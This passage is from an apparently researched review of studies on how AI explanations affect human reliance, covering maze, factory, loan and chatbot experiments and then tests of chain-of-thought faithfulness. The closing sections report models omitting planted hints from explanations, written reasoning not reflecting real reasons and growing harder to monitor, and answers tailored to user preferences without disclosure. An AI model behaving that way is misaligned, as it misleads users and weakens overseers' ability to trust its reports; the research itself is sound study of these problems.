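The forcing functions had other drawbacks. Participants found these versions more complex, and the more people trusted or liked the version they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more. When the AI was wrong, they both removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

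Every version with AI advice included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped. It also can't show that people read the explanations more carefully when they had to pause, because they may just have used the pause to form their own opinion.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that overreliance is a strategic choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer unchecked when checking isn't worth the effort.

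A simplified version of the account fits in one line. Suppose a user thinks the AI is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *V*, and checking costs effort *c* and always reveals the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth *pV* on average, and checking is worth *V* − *c*. Checking is therefore the better choice when

$$c < (1-p)\,V$$

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worthwhile as long as the effort feels like losing less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns 1 cent, the limit is a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing that effort, but only if checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the tasks.

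They tested this with mazes, which are also Fok and Weld's main example. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

As the researchers predicted, the line did not reduce overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), because people could easily solve these themselves. They expected a benefit in medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find one. In large mazes (50 by 50), the line did reduce overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis people's answers were also more accurate.

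The team then gave some people the same routes in words ("left, up, right" and so on). Overreliance was higher with the words than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with no explanation. The words gave every step of the route, as the line did, but took far more work to check. For a version that was very easy to check, the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

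In a further experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when solving a maze correctly earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In a final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results are good evidence that people will use an explanation when it makes checking the answer easy enough. But the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. Most real systems don't guarantee this. For example, a polished argument for the wrong option in a logic question has no error that is as easy to see.

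The inequality also implies that an explanation could backfire. If it makes the AI look more competent, the user's estimate of *p* rises. A user who thinks the AI is right 99% of the time should put no more than half a cent's worth of effort into checking an answer worth 50 cents. The same explanation could therefore make checking easier but seem less necessary. The maze experiments were not designed to detect this, since the researchers tried to keep trust constant, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was.

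### Factory workers and radiologists

Most participants so far were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested people doing their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. All saw a quality score from an AI, and about half also saw a heatmap that coloured possible defects identified by the AI. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

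Both groups did better with heatmaps. The workers' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and faultless boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, slightly above the 95.6% the AI achieved alone. The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. Neither group took longer to decide.

The two improvements came about differently, as the shares of right and wrong advice that people accepted make clear:

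| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, as the early researchers had hoped. The radiologists accepted more of both, and became more accurate mainly because the AI was right more often than wrong. Their result therefore looks more like the results of Bansal and colleagues than the factory workers' result.

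A likely reason is that the factory workers could check the spots the heatmap coloured. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they only had to compare the same spot on both to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a coloured patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Expertise seems to matter less. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to untrained online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

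### An explainer that answers questions

As language models spread, researchers began to use them to explain other systems' predictions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was 70% accurate. Participants first decided alone and could change their decision after seeing the advice. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which facts had mattered most and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the prediction. Of these four, one used a dashboard with tabs, one used a scripted chat, and one used a scripted chat that also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision. The fourth could question a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

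| | Final decisions that were right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All four groups with explanations were much more likely than the advice-only group to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and the GPT-4 group did so more often than the dashboard group.

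People who used the dashboard or a scripted chat also rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice. The researchers compared the facts participants named as most important with those that had weighed most in the AI's predictions. The GPT-4 group did worse on this test than the other three groups with explanations. The researchers suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They did not measure the illusion directly, but people who felt they understood the AI better tended to over-rely on it more. According to the paper's abstract, conversation also led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but those differences were not significant.

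Lack of effort doesn't obviously explain these results. Participants had to look at at least two explanations for each application, and the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the advice-only group. Participants also committed to an answer first, one of the measures that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Evidently, committing first is not enough when the explanations give people no way to test the advice. All five kinds of explanation described how the AI had treated an application, but knowing that it gave most weight to an applicant's credit history doesn't tell a person with no lending experience whether it should have done so.

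### Pooled results

Two meta-analyses have combined many such experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result compared the performance of people with AI help, people alone and the AI alone. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggested that the field focus less on explanations.

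The same team's newer analysis suggests the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI help than alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain. It comes from one of many exploratory tests, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for new experiments to test. Even if explanations did cause the gain, people may simply have accepted more advice from systems that outperformed them, which is the flaw that Bansal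 and colleagues found in the early experiments.

Both analyses pooled measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so neither estimates how explanations affect the calibration or discrimination of people's confidence. They also tested only whether an explanation was present, not what it contained. They would therefore treat a route drawn through a maze and the same route described in words as the same treatment and average their effects, although only one of them reduced overreliance.

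The results in the 2024 analysis varied greatly. In the comparison between people working with AI and the better of the person or the AI alone, about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some of this variation arose because the effect of an explanation depends on other features of the experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

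## Experiments on how much detail an explanation gives

Most experiments on detail change an explanation's length and information together, although longer explanations are not always more informative. Their results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the added text contained anything that differed between right and wrong answers, and whether readers could have noticed it.

### Explanations with no content

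One way to separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of its information is to add a reason that gives no information. In Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, experimenters asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

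People do not always ignore what a reason contains. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) describes three more studies at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason they heard.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real explanations, which described the calorie calculations and gave the system's certainty.

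People who saw either real or empty explanations generally reported more trust than people who saw none, and trust was about the same for both kinds. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four out of ten in each of the other groups.

Ten people per group is too few for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the differences for significance. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than to the mere appearance of a reason.

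Eiband and colleagues conclude that other experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or from its mere presence. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, random highlights served as the empty explanations, and they produced much of the benefit of real highlights.

Poor explanations can also reduce reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group that got no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues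 (2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. A weak explanation seems to help a system's reputation mainly when users don't examine it or can't see that it is weak.

### More detail about how a system works

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who marked one another's essays. An algorithm combined the marks and adjusted them for harsh and lenient markers. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third saw the description along with the individual marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Everyone then answered questions about their understanding of the grading, its fairness and accuracy, and their trust in their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

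| | Grade only | Grade and description | Grade, description and individual marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade clearly lower than the learner expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the description was associated with higher trust, but adding the individual marks eliminated the gain. Among other learners, the amount of detail made no reliable difference to trust. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide "not too little and not too much" transparency.

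That advice is about keeping users' trust, and it may not make their trust well founded. The learners who saw the individual marks had the most evidence about their grades. If three peers had given an essay very different marks, the learner who wrote it would have had good reason to trust the grade less. Kizilcec suggests instead that the marks confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing outcome. The experiment can't settle this because it had no independent measure of whether the grades were right. It was also small, with 103 learners spread over six cells of the table.

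In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two meanings of "more detail". An explanation is *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system, and *sound* to the extent that its contents are true of the system. Soundness is close to faithfulness, and completeness to detail.

The researchers built a music recommender that chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness and tempo. They gave 17 people up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper. The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound showed a simplified substitute that tested only one feature. The most complete explanations added a flow chart of the whole process, the system's certainty about each song and a longer list of listeners with similar taste.

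People given explanations that were both sound and complete got three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender. Those given complete but unsound explanations had the second-best understanding on average, but this group also gave the three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations. People given sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more but had some of the worst understanding. Trust in an explanation therefore did not reliably indicate how much a person had learned from it.

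Participants also could not tell whether an explanation lacked soundness or completeness. Their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, so people with complete but unsound explanations wrongly thought them incomplete too. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used.

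Each group had only four or five people. A researcher asked them after every song why the system had chosen it, so they probably studied the explanations far more closely than ordinary users would. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people can learn from detail than of what they usually learn. It measured how well people understood the system but did not test whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

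A much larger set of experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, did test whether people could spot bad predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model appeared to use two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its workings.

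The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two were odd (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model's predictions for them were far off. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who did not see them.

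The researchers suspected that participants overlooked the unusual apartments because they had so much information to look at. Two later experiments gave some support for this. Showing the model's workings no longer did any harm when people estimated each price before they saw the model, or when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The workings were accurate and detailed but the same for every apartment, while the message was short and appeared only where the prediction was likely to be wrong.

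General information about language models may also have little effect on users' trust or confidence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of warning people about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Adding a mechanistic explanation to the warnings did not significantly change people's trust or their confidence in their decisions about relying on the models.

### Longer explanations from chatbots

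The main evidence on length in chatbot answers comes from Steyvers and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 explanations of the colliding carts appeared at the start. Their two main experiments had 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 336 trivia questions. Participants read an answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models wrote these post-hoc supporting explanations after the researchers had recorded the answers.

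In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. So the explanations gave users very little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

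In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, with a median of nine words, stated only how sure the model was. Each length came in sure, somewhat sure and not sure versions.

People were more confident when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. They were least confident when they saw only the statement of certainty. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one.

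Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the statements of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right. A confident tone was therefore no more common for right answers than for wrong ones, but it still affected people's estimates.

The long explanations contained more claims than the short ones, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length. A physicist might have found errors in them that a nine-word statement could not reveal, but few participants could. When participants chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. For readers like these, the longer explanations added material that could impress them but little that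 they could check. The likelihood-ratio calculation illustrated this danger, in which longer explanations convince readers of nearly every answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the data from the second experiment rather than building and testing such a system, and kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's probability was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above that. Each question appeared about equally often with each level of certainty, so this rule would have discarded roughly two thirds of the responses.

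| | Model's internal confidence | Users with ordinary explanations | Users with matched wording (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

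This sizeable improvement came from a few words that carried information about the answer. However, the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain. The gains were similar when the researchers selected cases in the same way.

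No participant used a system whose stated certainty consistently indicated how likely it was to be correct. People might learn to rely on such a system's wording more than these participants did, or they might stop noticing it.

Judging the model better also did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments with GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%; with PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Selecting the cases with matched wording did not improve participants' accuracy. As in the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who knew when to doubt the AI had no better answer of their own. In real life they could look the answer up or ask someone, so knowing when to doubt the AI is more useful there than it was in these experiments.

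The overconfidence in these experiments is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions spread evenly across the models' levels of confidence, so many were difficult for the models. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right about 85% of the time would have been overconfident in the experiment, even though that expectation was reasonable outside it. The choice of questions explains less of the large gap between users' discrimination and the models', since both faced the same questions.

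The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and PaLM 2 from 2023, and today's systems answer questions of this kind far more accurately. No one appears to have published a repeat of the length experiment with a current model. Greater accuracy alone would reduce overconfidence, but it would not help users find the remaining errors. It is still unclear whether long explanations from newer models make those errors easier or harder to notice.

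### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with another kind of detail, links to sources. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they agreed with a correct one (5.97).

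Participants then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or challenging its answer. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because they had received more information or had seen ChatGPT repeat itself. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it shows how a longer conversation can raise users' confidence without changing their answers.

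Details also affected whether people thought an explanation faithfully described how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Nine of the 16 participants thought the explanations did so at least partly. Some were persuaded by the step-by-step layout of a maths answer, and others by the presence of sources. Three participants strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT had been trained to produce text that looks like an explanation.

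For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 people and told them about an AI system called Theta. Theta was fictional, and the researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each participant saw Theta's responses to eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and also answered the questions themselves. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each group of four, one response had only an explanation, one had only three links to sources, one had both, and one had neither.

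The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The explanations supported right and wrong answers in the same style, like those Bansal and colleagues wrote for the logic questions. Each was one paragraph of at most 180 words.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
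| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

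Sources raised people's confidence even when Theta was wrong, although by less than when it was right. With sources alone, average confidence was nearly the same when Theta was right (5.50) as when it was wrong (5.43). People rated their confidence in their own final answers, so these averages include cases where someone confidently rejected what Theta said.

People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues took facts from two *Weird But True* children's books, tested 32 questions on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half of them got right, which is worse than guessing. On such questions the wrong answer usually looks more plausible, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often people adopt wrong answers in ordinary use. The comparison between kinds of response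 is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned which kind of response each question received.

Theta was also right only half the time, and which kind of response serves users best depends on this. If Theta were right with probability *a*, and people went on agreeing at the rates in the table, the share of questions they got right would be

$$78.2a + 17.2(1-a)\ \text{with explanations}, \qquad 73.4a + 31.8(1-a)\ \text{with sources}$$

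The 17.2 and 31.8 are the percentages of people who rejected Theta's wrong answers and so got the question right. The two totals are equal when *a* is about 0.75. For a system that is right 90% of the time, people would get 72% right with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. But someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right, so the higher score with explanations here would not show better judgement.

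Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. In one, Theta answered yes to the Brazil question, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when the explanation did not, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation, but most people still accepted the answer even though the text in front of them showed it was wrong. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

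Similarly, people have to use sources to benefit from them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked at least one link every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong and people clicked, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click and 20% when they had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. They also spent about twice as long on the question.

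Even people who clicked the links failed to catch nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. That is discouraging, because these links were better than many that chatbots provide. All of them were real and relevant, and they mostly led to accurate information. Broken or irrelevant links would be just as reassuring to people who never click, and less helpful to people who do.

In the think-aloud study, people checked sources much more often. One participant accepted a wrong answer about how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. People reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and 7 of these involved checking sources. But participants were on a video call with a researcher, which probably made them more diligent.

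### Information about where an answer came from

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that length alone does not make people accept AI answers. Participants judged whether answers were right using different kinds of material, including the full document as a PDF and supporting text written by a language model. They judged wrong answers considerably less accurately with the model's text than with the PDF, although overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. The PDF is longer, but readers have to find the evidence in it, and it does not argue for the answer.

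An explanation can also point out what is wrong with an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system finds. They showed crowd workers pairs of responses to the same question, one good and one deliberately limited. To make the limited ones, they gave the model documents that covered only part of the topic, or no documents at all. Workers first chose the response they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

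The good responses came with explanations such as a list of supporting passages or a note that the response covered several aspects of the topic. The limited ones came with warnings, such as that the response had no traceable origin or might have missed an important point. Workers trusted the good response more than the limited one in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards. In 69 cases, they switched from the limited response to the good one.

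These explanations were mostly short, but they differed systematically between good and bad responses, unlike the explanations for Theta's right and wrong answers. They resemble the imaginary chatbot's truthful report that it recalled an answer rather than looked it up. Workers did not always care about such information. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best, and some preferred a limited response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

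The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone saw the pairs without explanations first and with explanations immediately afterwards, so they could easily guess which response the researchers wanted them to prefer. Participants also chose the response they trusted more, which doesn't show whether their trust was justified, because an answer from memory can still be correct.

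Most importantly, every explanation was truthful. Łajewska and Balog had created the limited responses themselves, so they could attach the right warning to each. A deployed system would have to detect its own shortcomings and report them accurately. If it attached convincing passages to a bad response, users who habitually trust responses with sources would be misled.

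## Tests of whether models' stated reasons are their real reasons

Łajewska and Balog had created the flaws they warned about, but nobody knows for certain why a language model gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore test the model's stated reasons indirectly. They usually change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. These tests need no human participants.

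### Planted hints

Suppose a model correctly answers "velocity" to the question about the colliding carts. Researchers then add the line "A physics professor thinks the answer is momentum" to the prompt. The model now picks "momentum" and explains that collisions conserve momentum, so the two carts must end up with the same amount. (Collisions do conserve total momentum, but the heavier cart ends up with more of it.) Only the added line differs between the two prompts, so it probably changed the answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention the professor leaves out that cause.

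One question proves little, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Researchers therefore use hundreds of questions and calculate a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{answers the hint changed, with an explanation that mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers the hint changed}}$$

If the hint changes 40 answers and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. A model that always mentions the hint could still misreport every other cause of its answers, since the test covers only the hint.

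In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The features influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so extra detail was not a sign of faithfulness.

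Those rates were low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

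The acknowledgement rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement, so the jump from 25% to 89.9% can't be taken as progress. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that took the form of a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

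A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the search can't establish that because a short answer leaves out most of a long trace anyway. Either way, someone who read only the answers would usually not have learned about the hint.

Whether a hint is helpful may also affect whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a model can often find a sound argument for the answer a helpful hint points to, and gives that argument instead of mentioning the hint.

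### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning but not the question. If cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it did not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on the reasoning.

In one of their problems, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written steps clearly affected the answer in this case.

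The eight sets of questions varied greatly in how often the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning. The two answers differed on more than 60% of algebra problems but fewer than 10% of easy science questions. The model got 96% of those science questions right with or without reasoning, so the steps it wrote were mostly a justification for an answer it could already give.

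Reasoning that determines a model's answer doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. Answers to one set of logic questions depended on the written reasoning more than answers to any other set except algebra, yet accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it. Knowing that these answers depended on the reasoning would have given users no reason to be more confident in them.

Two further tests checked for reasoning that the trace did not show. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, which suggests the model was not using the extra time for hidden calculation. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, so the model did not seem to be storing information in its choice of words.

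Those two results come from a 2023 model and may not hold today. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most tasks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their written reasoning may leave out more of the steps they use to reach an answer.

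Even when a trace does drive the answer, a later explanation may not mention what was in it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting reasons into models' traces reliably changed their outputs. When the inserted reason was extreme, the models' explanations almost never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B, one of the models tested, disclosed such reasons 17.9% of the time. Explanations mentioned plausible reasons more often, but most models still omitted them more than half the time.

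### Preferences that the user never typed

Outside the laboratory, what a model knows about its user is a more common influence on its answers than a hint from a fictional professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of which side the user favoured. These signs were either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as emails, notes or browser history. The preference was stated outright in some cases and had to be inferred in others.

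The test was stricter than a check for mentions. A trace passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often tailoring went unrecorded:

$$\text{unrecorded}=\text{share of answers that follow the preference}\times(1-\text{share of those whose trace says so})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the trace discloses this for 40% of them, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without disclosing it.

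All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool, or when they had to infer it, than when the user's message contained it. Delivering the preference through a tool instead of the message increased unrecorded tailoring by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring rose when the preference was in the user's message.

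Some of this apparent tailoring may be coincidence, though. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference without being influenced by it. If information that comes through tools influences models less, a larger share of the matches in those cases would be accidental, and a trace that didn't mention tailoring would be accurate for them. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding cases in which the model already took a firm position without any sign of the user's preference, but they could not eliminate it.

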